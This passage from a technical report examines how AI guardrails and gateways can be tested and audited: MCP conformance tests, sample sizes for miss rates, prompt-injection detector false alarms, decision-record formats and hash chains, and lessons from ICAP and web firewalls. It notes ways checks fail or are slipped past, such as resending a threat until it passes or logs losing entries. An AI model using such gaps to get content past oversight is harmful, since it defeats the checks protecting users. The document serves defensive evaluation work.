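The test results also help to grade MCP's official software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed three tiers in *SDKs Tiering System*. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 kit must pass 100% of the scored tests and a Tier 2 kit 80%, while Tier 3 has no minimum. A kit that keeps failing for four weeks can drop a tier. No tier requires support for extensions, so if MCP adopted interceptors as an extension, a kit could be in Tier 1 without supporting them.

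### What the July 2026 release taught

The July 2026 version of MCP was the first to require conformance tests for new proposals, according to Carleton (2026), an Anthropic engineer who leads the testing work. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that all four kits then in Tier 1 supported the new version on release day. GitHub (2026), whose server was ready before the release, found that strict tests make AI-written code much easier to verify.

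About half of the new requirements have no test. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, which tracks the official tests for an independent toolkit, covers twelve proposals from the release with 159 requirements in total. Of these, 79 have a check, 78 have a documented exclusion and two have neither. Eighteen of the exclusions concern text that the release made unnecessary or moved to an extension. Most of the others concern behaviour that a tester can't observe from outside. For example, servers must protect certain data from tampering. The suite can check that a server rejects altered data, but it can't inspect how the server protects it, so that requirement is excluded.

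Two of the other reasons for skipping requirements would matter for guardrails. The suite tests only clients and servers, so it skips requirements on intermediaries such as security gateways. Log entries don't appear in the messages, so it also skips a recommendation to log a warning.

A perfect score can mean different things in different versions of the suite. According to the MCP blog, the Ruby kit passed all 30 server tests in July and all 67 in August. The PHP kit also passes all 67, but MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* puts it in Tier 3, partly because it passes only 10 of the 50 client tests. A contract that requires "100% MCP conformance" should therefore name the version of the suite and the role the product plays.

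Even these tests can give different results from one run to the next. *Conformance evidence*, the test record of an MCP package for the Elixir language, describes two timing faults in an earlier version that made some tests fail occasionally. After fixing them, the developers ran the full suite ten times without a failure. The current version passes all 37 scored tests for the July release but fails 30 assertions in unscored tests, all for an extension that the package doesn't offer.

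A good test kit doesn't guarantee a compliant product. In April, *Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026) reported that 94% of 41,924 MCP servers had failed at least one check. Dreyer's company sells MCP infrastructure and evaluation tools, but anyone could verify the study's finding that the official suite had no tests for the most common failures. In August, the developer of mcpgantlet, a small testing tool, sent five public servers a request marked as coming from an attacker's website. Four accepted it, although MCP had required servers to reject such requests since well before July. The audit could have reported about 40 violations, but 26 of those involved new rules that were not in the MCP versions the servers were built for.

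Dreyer blames the failures on a lack of consequences, since clients connect to non-compliant servers anyway. Guardrail buyers have more leverage because they can make payment depend on passing a named test.

### Five checks for a guardrail interface

A guardrail standard could use the same method. In the draft below, a check is deterministic if a compliant product passes it every time, so one confirmed failure proves a fault. The gateway tests replace the guardrail with a short program that always returns the same reply, and use a stand-in model that records what it receives.

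| Requirement | Test | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A guardrail MUST return one permitted verdict, with a reason if it blocks | Send 100 prepared check calls, including empty and very long texts, and check the format of each reply | Yes |
| 2. A gateway MUST NOT forward content after a block | Have the stand-in guardrail block everything, and confirm that the stand-in model receives nothing | Yes |
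| 3. A gateway MUST forward changed text exactly as the guardrail returned it | Have the stand-in guardrail replace 555-0142 with [PHONE], in ordinary and streamed replies | Yes |
| 4. A fail-closed gateway MUST block when the guardrail doesn't answer | Keep the stand-in guardrail silent beyond the time limit | Yes, with a margin for timing |
| 5. A guardrail MUST block threats of violence | Send the threat to strangle the courier and several hundred others | No |

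On streamed replies, agentgateway would fail the third of these checks because it sends the original text even when the guardrail has masked it. That check is one of three, out of the five, that test the gateway, so a suite that skipped intermediaries, as MCP's does, would miss the fault.

The fifth check doesn't belong in a conformance suite because its result depends on which threats the tester picks and on whether the buyer's policy treats an obvious joke as a threat. Antivirus software has a partial substitute in the EICAR test file, a harmless piece of text that products detect by agreement. Administrators use it to confirm that a scanner is running. An agreed phrase could make the guardrail check deterministic in the same way, but a guardrail that recognised only that phrase would pass.

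### How many harmful items a detection test needs

Suppose a guardrail misses a share *p* of harmful messages, and a tester draws *n* harmful messages at random from the traffic the guardrail will handle. If the results are independent, the chance that the guardrail catches all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants to support the claim that *p* is at most 1%. A guardrail that misses exactly 1% will still get a perfect score with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a worse guardrail will do so less often. For 95% confidence, the tester makes *n* large enough to keep that probability at or below 5%:

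0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 harmful messages and no misses. For a miss rate of at most 0.1%, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995. The number of messages needed with no misses is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the maximum miss rate. A single miss raises the first requirement from 299 messages to 473.

Few current guardrails could pass such a test. PolyGuard-8B, which missed 9.58% of harmful prompts in the benchmark described earlier, would have almost no chance of catching 299 similar prompts in a row. For products like this, estimating the miss rate makes more sense than demanding a perfect score. If a guardrail misses 50 of 1,000 harmful messages, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 3.7% to 6.5%.

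These figures apply only to traffic like the sample. If a test set is 90% crude insults and 10% disguised refund frauds, a guardrail that misses 0.1% of the insults and 9% of the frauds has an overall miss rate of 0.99%. If the shop's harmful traffic has the opposite mix, the same guardrail misses 8.11% of it. Enlarging the original sample would not reveal this, because the extra items would also be mostly insults.

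The same problem affects false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless text. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and 66.9% of those in another, τ-bench. A buyer who tested it on thousands of web pages could reasonably conclude that it rarely raises false alarms, and then find that it stops most of an agent's work.

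Each claim needs its own sample. To support a 1% miss rate for each of MLCommons's 12 hazards in each of ten languages, a tester would need 299 items for each of 120 combinations, or 35,880 in total. Even then, a guardrail that missed slightly more than 1% in every combination would pass about six of the 120 tests by chance. If the items come from live traffic in which one message in a thousand is harmful, the tester would have to label about 299,000 randomly sampled messages to find 299 harmful ones.

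### Public and secret test sets

Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public dataset, but vendors can also train on that dataset, sometimes unintentionally. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guardrails and, unusually, discloses how much of the developer's own training data overlaps with the tests. The overlap is at least 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection set and 21.3% for the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a general safety benchmark. The developer's model caught 99.9% of the Russian attacks but 88% of the English ones. For two larger models in the comparison, YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard, the Russian and English scores were within two percentage points of each other. Extra Russian training may explain part of the developer's larger gap, but a buyer can't tell how much.

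*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests that the models may have been trained on those benchmarks. The new prompts may also have been harder. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to run both the public and the new prompts through a guardrail known not to have been trained on the public ones.

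A secret test set, such as MLCommons's hidden prompts, avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check its labels or how closely it resembles their traffic. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, because the tester has to send every item there. A vendor that logs requests could have the whole set after one round of testing.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) uses both private and public data to test how well guardrails detect instructions hidden in legal contracts. The researchers can't release their private collection, so they repeated the test on a public collection of contracts, where off-the-shelf guardrails had similar limitations. They also published the injected instructions and matching harmless text. Others can check the public test, and buyers can insert the same material into their own confidential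 documents.

### What recent comparisons found

The best-known products don't always have independent results. On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index still marked its lab tests as pending for all 17 guardrails it listed. Research comparisons provide some independent results, but mostly for models that anyone can download.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* ran detectors on tool outputs from ordinary agent tasks. These outputs contained no instructions, so every flag was a false alarm.

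| Detector | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |

The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged because one task can involve several tool calls, and a false alarm on any of them stops the task. Detectors that did well on one agent benchmark tended to do well on the other, so the benchmark results are probably somewhat informative about other agents too. However, they do not measure misses, so a detector that never flagged anything would top this table.

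*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) measured missed attacks and false alarms in LLM Guard, an open-source product. One test set mixed attacks with harmless prompts that used similar language, such as a question about how an attack works. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the harmless prompts, LLM Guard caught only 0.29% of the attacks. At 1%, it caught none. The researchers built this set to be difficult, so LLM Guard should do better on ordinary traffic. They were also comparing it with their own models. In July, two months after the paper came out, LLM Guard's developers stopped maintaining the product.

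### Updates, repeated questions and languages

A detection result applies only to the version tested. Vendors update their models to catch new attacks or reduce false alarms, and any update can change verdicts on messages that the old version handled correctly. If a vendor ships a new model every month and a certification test takes three months, each certificate will cover a model that has already been replaced.

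Guardrails built on language models can also give different verdicts on the same message. A guardrail that blocks a particular threat nine times out of ten will probably pass a single test, but someone who sends the threat ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once, if the attempts are independent. Testers can detect this inconsistency by running each item several times. Repeated runs of one message still count as one item in the sample-size calculation, because they provide little information about other messages.

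Results in one language may not carry over to another. Translating a test set is the easiest way to check, but it doesn't test a wider range of attacks. Some of the benchmarks in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* are translations of the same 4,417 items, and the paper warns against treating them as independent. A literal translation also leaves out slang and local insults, which a native speaker would have to add.

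Attackers adapt to the guardrails they meet, so a miss rate measured on old attacks is likely to understate the rate on new ones.

### Lessons from antivirus tests

Antivirus companies have faced many of these problems for decades. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) responded by setting rules for tests instead of a pass mark for products. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out a procedure that any tester can follow. After a test, vendors have a fair chance to comment on how it went and raise objections. AMTSO then reviews the data and comments, decides whether the tester met the standard and publishes the outcome. A product's poor result still stands if the test was compliant.

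This would help with guardrails because they are easy to misconfigure. A tester who entered Fiddler's settings in the wrong form, for instance, might never turn on the check for personal data. The vendor would notice the mistake immediately, and readers could decide whether the correction mattered.

AMTSO's principles also require testers to confirm that samples labelled malicious really are, according to eWeek's report on the first version. This is harder for guardrails, because an analyst can run a suspicious program and see it steal passwords, but whether medical advice without a disclaimer is harmful depends on the policy. For a guardrail test to be fair, testers therefore have to publish the policy and let each vendor configure its product for it. The first principle eWeek listed is that testing must not endanger the public, which is a reason to delay publishing attacks that still work.

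AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) adds that many tests have focused on detection rates alone. This could mislead a guardrail buyer. In the experiment by Sigdel and Baral described earlier, the detector found most of the planted secrets even when the policy blocked nothing. A whole-product test would count how many secrets left the system.

### FIPS 140 and the cost of a patch

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint US and Canadian government programme issues the certificate. The certificate lists the module's version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it.

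If the vendor patches the module, the new version may fall outside the certificate until the programme approves it, even if the patch fixes a security flaw. An agency may then have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping the certified part small. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, puts its validated code in a separate component, so users can update the rest without affecting the certificate.

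A guardrail vendor could similarly get a certificate for the code that reads check calls and returns verdicts, but not for the model. This would work for the first check in the table above. But it would help buyers less than it does in cryptography, because the model is the part of a guardrail that matters most to them and changes most often.

Cryptographic modules are also easier to test than detectors, because an encryption algorithm has a known correct output for a given key, message and set of parameters. A laboratory can check the module's output against the correct one and doesn't need to estimate how often the module encrypts correctly on some population of messages. A FIPS-style certificate for detection would have the slow approvals of FIPS 140 without giving the same assurance.

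### Test designs that could work

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Anyone can repeat the test | Vendors can train on it |
| Fixed secret set | Harder to train on | Outsiders can't inspect it, and hosted vendors receive the items |
| Rotating hidden sets, published after use | New items each time, with later inspection | Expensive, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable |
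| Private set with a public counterpart | Covers confidential material | Outsiders can repeat only part of the test |
| Error rates published by the vendor | Can cover every version and threshold | Someone has to verify them |

Rotating hidden test sets are probably the best basis for comparing products. A tester could collect new items every quarter, test all the guardrails in the same week and then publish the items, except for any attacks that still work. A vendor that logged the items would gain little, because the next round would use different ones. To compare rounds, the tester could run the same unchanged, downloadable guardrail in each one. If its miss rate rose from 5% to 8%, the new set would be harder for that guardrail, and other vendors' scores might have fallen for the same reason.

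Monthly updates can make quarterly test results out of date, so vendors should also publish the calibration data described earlier, along with the number and language of the test items. Buyers can check these figures themselves, because disproving a claimed rate can take far fewer items than supporting one. If a vendor claims a 1% miss rate and the guardrail misses six of 100 harmful messages drawn from the traffic that the claim covers, the claim is almost certainly wrong. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 1% would miss six or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

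## Whether common records make safety checks auditable

Conformance and detection tests show how a product behaves on messages a tester prepared. An outsider needs the decision record for a check to find out what happened to a particular customer's message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats an AI agent as auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards.

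The argument that common interfaces make safety checks auditable has four premises:

1. A common record format lets an outsider compare systems.
2. The records are true.
3. The records cover the actions that matter.
4. The auditor can see the records and can tell a right verdict from a wrong one.

An interface standard can settle the format. Whether the other premises hold depends mostly on who keeps the records and who may read them.

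### What an auditor needs to re-run a decision

Suppose a customer complains that the shop blocked a harmless message. An auditor could send the same text to the same guardrail with the same settings and compare the verdicts. If the customer still has the message, the shop doesn't need to have stored it. The shop can instead store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and use it to confirm that the customer's copy is the original, since changing a single character produces a different hash.

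The table compares the auditor's needs with the reply that a guardrail sends to LiteLLM.

| What the auditor needs | In the reply? | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| The input or its hash | No | LiteLLM, which sent the text |
| Guardrail version | No | The guardrail vendor |
| Policy version | No | The vendor, or the shop if it wrote the policy |
| Score and category | Only as text in the reason for a block | The vendor |
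| Threshold | No | LiteLLM, if the shop sets it there |
| Verdict | Yes | LiteLLM |
| What the gateway then did | No | LiteLLM |
| Any failure | No | LiteLLM |

The missing guardrail version is probably the most serious gap, because a re-run six months later may use a different model. LiteLLM can send its own version number with each check, but the reply has no field for the guardrail's version. The threshold is also hard to establish, because a developer can set a custom one for a single request. One of LiteLLM's examples uses 0.9 this way, so finding 0.8 in the shop's configuration file wouldn't prove that 0.8 applied to the customer's message.

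LiteLLM handles failures better. An administrator can set `fail_on_error` to false, which lets a request through after any guardrail error, including a garbled reply. LiteLLM logs each bypass at its "critical" level with the call and conversation identifiers, so an auditor can count and find these cases.

A vendor can keep a fuller record on its own servers, but the auditor then has to get logs from two companies and match them by call identifier, whereas a common record would hold everything in one place.

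Lists of audit fields written for compliance don't necessarily let an auditor repeat a safety check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises one such list, which includes the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it used, the operation and the outcome of the policy check. These fields would help an auditor work out who was responsible for an action such as a refund. But the list doesn't include the threshold or the guardrail version, which the auditor would need to repeat the check.

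### A record of one blocked request

Here is a sample record for the threat to strangle the courier, which guardrail A scored at 0.9. The field names and the shortened hash are invented.

```json
{"time": "2026-12-04T14:07:31Z",
 "call_id": "c-20931",
 "checked": "user_message",
 "input_hash": "5be1...c07a",
 "guardrail": "A",
 "guardrail_version": "3.2",
 "policy_version": "shop-14",
 "category": "violence",
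 "score": 0.9,
 "threshold": 0.8,
 "verdict": "block",
 "gateway_action": "blocked",
 "failure": null}
```

The record needs separate fields for the verdict and the gateway's action because the two can differ. If the shop were running guardrail A in audit mode, the verdict would still be "block" but the gateway would have forwarded the message. If the guardrail had timed out and the gateway had failed open, there would be no verdict, and the last field would contain the reason. A log with one field for both would show that message as allowed, as if the guardrail had checked it.

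Microsoft's OpenTelemetry package can already record much of this. Its description of a guardrail check has 15 fields, including the guardrail's version, the policy's version and a hash of the input, but none for the threshold. Only two fields are mandatory, the type of content checked and the decision, so a developer can produce a valid record that an auditor couldn't use to repeat the check.

Microsoft's code example also shows how a record can be inaccurate. It creates the record with the decision "allow" before the guardrail runs, and changes the decision to "deny" after the guardrail finds hate speech. If the guardrail raised an error between those steps, the record might still contain "allow". A safer initial value would be "not evaluated".

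### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

The logging standard OpenTelemetry is the most likely place to define a common decision record. Its semantic conventions specify each field's name and meaning. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that the project moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository in June so they could develop independently. These conventions cover calls to models, agents' steps and MCP traffic, among other things. They also include an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation, which could record part of a guardrail's verdict.

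These conventions are unfinished. In August, Wang found no official release. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported on 4 December that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", so field names can change. A company that built its audit reports on the current names might have to rewrite those reports.

Guardrail products use their own names. Microsoft's package calls the guardrail a "guardian". NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails calls each check a "rail" and labels its event names as specific to the product rather than part of OpenTelemetry's conventions. Products may also define errors differently. Mend's guardrail software marks a check as an error only if the guardrail itself failed, and treats a block as a successful check. LiteLLM blocks a request by raising an error. An auditor who compared error counts could therefore be comparing guardrail failures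 in one system with blocked requests in another.

Even a shared name with a written definition doesn't always make records comparable. Holloran gives the example of the number of input tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Suppose a request contains 10,000 tokens, and the provider has 9,000 of them stored from an earlier request. OpenAI reports 10,000 input tokens, but Anthropic reports 1,000 in its main input figure and lists the stored tokens separately. OpenTelemetry's convention calls for the total. A developer who copied each provider's figure into the shared field would make the same request look a tenth as large on Anthropic's service as on OpenAI's.

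If developers can get a simple count wrong, they are unlikely to make a score like "violence, 0.8" mean the same thing in every guardrail. Common records should work better for questions that don't depend on a definition of harm. A regulator could compare how many requests each company let through unchecked, how long its guardrails were down, and whether it was still running a version with a known fault. Differences in the companies' counts of violent messages would mostly reflect differences between their guardrails.

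### Whether the records are true

Most proposals for trustworthy records use a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. This makes edits easy to detect, but it doesn't reveal the loss of the newest entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The remaining chain is shorter but intact, so it passes verification with no trace of the refund. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges the same limitation in its log, whose verification also accepts an empty list.

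Shaw tested a system that saves each decision to disk before it tells the agent to proceed. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. Over 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways and compared the log with a separate list of what each client had been told. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that clients received. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the system replied before the data was safely on disk. Five crashes then lost seven decisions in total, at least one per crash, and every chain still passed verification.

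The careful version also left records of decisions that clients never used. In 287 cases the system recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor who counted every recorded "allow" as a completed action would count some refunds that never happened. To avoid this, the gateway or the tool would have to add a second entry once the action was complete.

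Saving first also slows the system. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a similar design at about 242 requests per second when it waited for the disk, against 27,193 when it didn't. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, which a customer waiting several seconds for a chatbot wouldn't notice. The limit on volume is a bigger problem. Shaw's system, running on a laptop, sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation. The retailer with a million requests a day and four checks on each would need 46 per second on average, and probably far more in the evening. Saving decisions to disk in batches or using a faster machine would raise the limit.

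Beshane's prototype also gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, which shows whether the record was safely on disk. A customer who kept the receipt could later challenge the shop to produce the matching record, which is an improvement on a log that only the shop holds. But a signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the receipt, not that the guardrail ran. The prototype also doesn't verify the user identities, model names or times that callers supply. A company that controlled the software, the log and the keys could sign a false history.

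An auditor therefore needs something the company can't rewrite. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out how to test the claim that a company's logs are complete and tamper-proof. Another party holds the keys and a checkpoint (a copy of the chain's hash at a known time), and the auditor compares the log with a record that the agent didn't write. According to the paper, this evidence still doesn't establish that the log is tamper-proof or that it includes events no second record covers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, which would also keep a checkpoint outside the company's control. The Agent Control Standard offers digital signatures as an optional profile, but a signature alone doesn't provide an outside witness.

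### Actions with no record

A control's placement determines which actions it can check, as Toyoda and colleagues point out, so its own records cannot show completeness.

For some actions, the auditor can find a second record elsewhere. The shop's payment provider has a list of every refund, and each refund that the assistant issued should match a decision record. If one has no match, either the check or its record is missing. This comparison works well for payments, deliveries and account deletions, but less well for bad advice, because the only other evidence may be the conversation itself.

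An empty log can also be misleading. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop could find out which by sending an agreed test phrase through the gateway every few minutes. If the expected block didn't appear in the log, someone would know to investigate.

### Telling a right verdict from a wrong one

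Suppose the shop has switched to guardrail B, which scores the message threatening the courier at 0.4 and allows it. The record contains the correct hash, version, threshold and verdict. An auditor who re-runs the check gets the same score and verdict. This proves that B followed its settings, but the threat still got through. To judge whether the verdict was wrong, the auditor needs the message itself and a policy that covers threats.

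Re-running a check can also fail if the vendor hosting the guardrail has retired the old version, or if the guardrail is built on a language model and gives a different answer the second time. A company can keep a copy of every version of a guardrail it downloads, but for a hosted one it would need the vendor to promise access to old versions, perhaps for a year.

The larger difficulty is that wrong blocks are much easier to find than misses. In the earlier comparison of two guardrails on a million requests, A missed 50 harmful requests and B missed 300. An auditor who read 1,000 of A's blocks would find that over 900 were mistakes. But if the auditor read 1,000 randomly chosen requests that the guardrail had allowed, the expected number of misses would be:

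- for A, 1,000 × 50 ÷ 989,060 ≈ 0.05
- for B, 1,000 × 300 ÷ 998,301 ≈ 0.30

The auditor would find no misses about 95% of the time with A and 74% of the time with B. In either case, the auditor could truthfully report that "a review of 1,000 allowed messages found no violations", which would sound reassuring even though both guardrails had let harmful requests through. Two better methods, both of which require the text of the messages, are to start from customers' complaints and to run a second guardrail over the stored messages and read the ones on which the two guardrails disagree.

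### The cost of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave prompts and replies out of records unless a developer chooses to include them. Mend's guardrail software also leaves them out by default, because many systems that store logs aren't safe for personal data. With these defaults, an auditor gets the guardrail's verdicts without the messages needed to judge them.

There are good reasons for the default. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that was sending a password to its monitoring vendor with every trace from one service. A program had started with the password in its command line, and a monitoring tool had recorded the whole line, though nobody had chosen to log the password. Kröhling's company sells tools that find such leaks, but the mechanism is plausible. Chat messages are a worse risk because customers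 often type personal details into them. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers log agents' inputs, outputs and reasoning, which could record the same details several times.

The problem is worst for a guardrail that protects privacy. To show that the phone-number masker worked, the shop would have to keep each message before and after masking, so its log would contain the phone numbers it had masked. LiteLLM's check calls can also include the user's email address, in which case a vendor that stored the full calls would know who wrote each message.

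Storing hashes avoids some of this, but Beshane warns that a hash doesn't hide information with few possible values. Anyone who guessed that a message read "My SSN is" followed by a nine-digit number could hash all billion possibilities on an ordinary computer and find the match, probably within minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, though the auditor then needs the key. A standard would also have to define exactly which text to hash. If one gateway hashed the customer's message and another hashed the whole conversation, the same complaint would produce different hashes.

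The shop's best option is probably to put only a hash of each message in the decision records and keep the messages themselves in a separate store that few people can open. It could delete most messages after a month and keep blocked messages, complaints and a random sample for longer. Deleting a message wouldn't break the hash chain, because the chain would contain only the message's hash. The auditor could still check that the records were intact, but could judge a verdict only if its message remained.

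### Who can demand the records

A common format doesn't give anyone the right to read the records. The shop's customers can ask for their own data under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, but the data they receive may not include the guardrail's version or threshold. A business that buys an AI service can ask for a contract that gives it more, including access to the guardrail vendor's logs. It should ask before signing, because the vendor has little reason to agree afterwards.

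Regulators have the clearest legal route to the logs. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can request a high-risk system's automatic logs from its provider, but the postponed duties haven't begun and probably won't cover the shop's assistant. Beshane adds that logging can support human oversight but doesn't by itself satisfy the Act's requirements for it.

An insurer generally has to rely on its contract to get decision records. It could refuse to cover an AI system that doesn't keep them, or ask for them before paying a claim. An insurer that covers hundreds of companies would benefit from a common format almost as much as a regulator would, since it could compare how often the companies' gateways fail open and set premiums accordingly.

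A court can order a company to hand over relevant records, but it can't recover messages the company has already deleted. It also gains the least from a common format, because it usually deals with one company's logs at a time and can have an expert explain them.

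## What happened with comparable web security standards

Common interfaces for AI guardrails are too new to have a track record, but several older web security standards have one. ICAP lets a web proxy send traffic to any vendor's scanner. A shared set of firewall rules and a payment-card requirement led many online shops to use similar products. Content Security Policy gives websites a common way to tell browsers which scripts may run. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had problems because security equipment along the route could handle only older versions.

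### ICAP: one proxy, any scanner

Companies often route employees' web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that fetches pages on the employees' behalf. By the early 2000s, many of these companies wanted to connect their proxy to a virus scanner or content filter from a different vendor. *Internet Content Adaptation Protocol (ICAP)* (Elson and Cerpa, 2003) specifies the messages that the proxy and the scanner or filter exchange. The proxy is comparable to an AI security gateway, and the scanner or filter to a guardrail.

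Suppose someone at the shop downloads an invoice from a supplier's website. The proxy fetches the file and sends it to the scanner, which can approve it, return a cleaned version or return an error page to show instead. The exchange is close to a modern check call:

| | ICAP | LiteLLM's guardrail interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker receives | A web request, or a response with the headers of its request | Texts, images, tool calls and user details; the full messages only on requests |
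| No change needed | Status 204 | `NONE` |
| Changed content | The new request or response | `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` with the new content |
| Block | An error page for the user | `BLOCKED` with a reason |
| Checker's version | A tag in every reply | No field |
| Checker fails | The proxy chooses what to do | The administrator chooses |

The version tag would be useful to an auditor of AI guardrails. Elson and Cerpa suggest that a virus scanner build the tag from its software version and the release number of its virus list. When the list changes, the tag changes too, and the proxy stops reusing "clean" results from the old list.

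ICAP also keeps the outcome of the check separate from the outcome for the user. With the other headers left out, a reply that blocks a request could look like this:

```
ICAP/1.0 200 OK
ISTag: "scanner7-list4150"

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
```

The first line means the scanner worked, and the last line is the error the user gets. A log that kept only the first line would make a blocked request look successful.

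A scanner that checks a response should also get the headers of the original request, which include the web address. But ICAP doesn't allow the same message to include the request's body, where a chat application normally puts the user's question. A guardrail behind ICAP would therefore have the same trouble with the bleach answer as one behind LiteLLM.

To save time, the proxy can send only the beginning of a file. A virus scanner can often approve a file from its type and first few bytes, and it requests the rest only if needed. This wouldn't work well for chatbot replies, because dangerous content can appear in the last sentence.

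ICAP doesn't specify when a proxy should request a check, which scanner it should use or what counts as harmful. Elson and Cerpa describe the protocol as "of limited use" without a policy framework, which they left for later. If a scanner returns an error, the proxy may show the error to the user, try again or, for a request, send it on unchecked. The scanner can also send the proxy a list of file types to skip. If the shop switched to a scanner whose list included web pages, the proxy could stop sending them for scanning, with no error message.

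ICAP became a de facto standard before anyone formally published it. In a note at the top of the 2003 document, the IETF's leadership wrote that ICAP was "already in widespread use" and that a working group was preparing a formal standard for the same job. That group published its own protocol in 2005, but products largely stayed with ICAP. Free software helped early users. *A framework for Internet Content Adaptation* (2002) combined an ICAP server with Squid, a popular open-source proxy, and let users plug in their own filters. Current use is hard to measure because ICAP messages travel inside company networks, which web surveys can't reach.

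Encryption has since made ICAP harder to use. Web Almanac's *Security*, a chapter in an annual survey of the web, found that over 98.8% of requests on mobile connections used HTTPS. A company's proxy can't read this traffic unless it decrypts it, which usually means installing the company's certificate on every employee's device. An AI gateway avoids this problem when the company's application sends it the text.

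ICAP services include virus scanners and content filters, and most guardrails are more like the filters. Two virus scanners will usually agree that a well-known worm is malicious, so a shared message format gives the buyer much of what it needs. Elson and Cerpa also mention filters that control which sites children can visit. Two of these filters could disagree about a page on contraception, and ICAP has no rule for deciding between them.

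### Shared firewall rules and the payment-card standard

A web application firewall checks the traffic to a website for attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and a badly written site runs them. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* describes the Core Rule Set, a free collection of detection rules for the open-source firewall ModSecurity and compatible products. The Core Rule Set goes further than a guardrail interface would, because vendors share the detection rules as well as the format.

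Several large vendors adopted the rules. OWASP CRS's *Engine and Integration Options* names Cloudflare, which offers them as one of its rule sets, and Fastly, which translated them for its own firewall engine. Microsoft's *Intelligent application protection from edge to cloud with Azure Web Application Firewall* announced support for version 3.2 of the shared rules in one Azure service and a set with Microsoft's own proprietary rules in another. Amazon sells a "Core rule set" with the same initials, but the OWASP project doesn't believe it is based on or related to theirs. Specifying only "CRS" in a contract would therefore be as ambiguous as specifying "ACS".

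Two firewalls with the same rules can behave differently. Each rule that a request matches adds points to its score, and the firewall blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold that the administrator can change. The administrator also chooses one of four "paranoia levels". Higher levels turn on more rules, which catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. If a customer reviewing a programming book writes, "Never run DROP TABLE on a live database," one shop's firewall might let the review through while another's, with the same rules but stricter settings, blocks it.

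#### A requirement that a product could meet

The major card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Requirement 6.6 of those rules required a business to protect its public web applications either by having them reviewed for vulnerabilities or by putting a firewall in front of them. The requirement took effect on 30 June 2008, according to the council's *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements*.

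Some sellers promoted the firewall as the easy option. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* reports that people asked whether a firewall removed the need to write secure applications, and that some in the industry boasted it was the best way to comply. An Out-Law News article argues that the either-or choice led many companies to rely too heavily on one approach. Neither article gives figures, so they are evidence of the problem but not of how many businesses bought a firewall only to comply.

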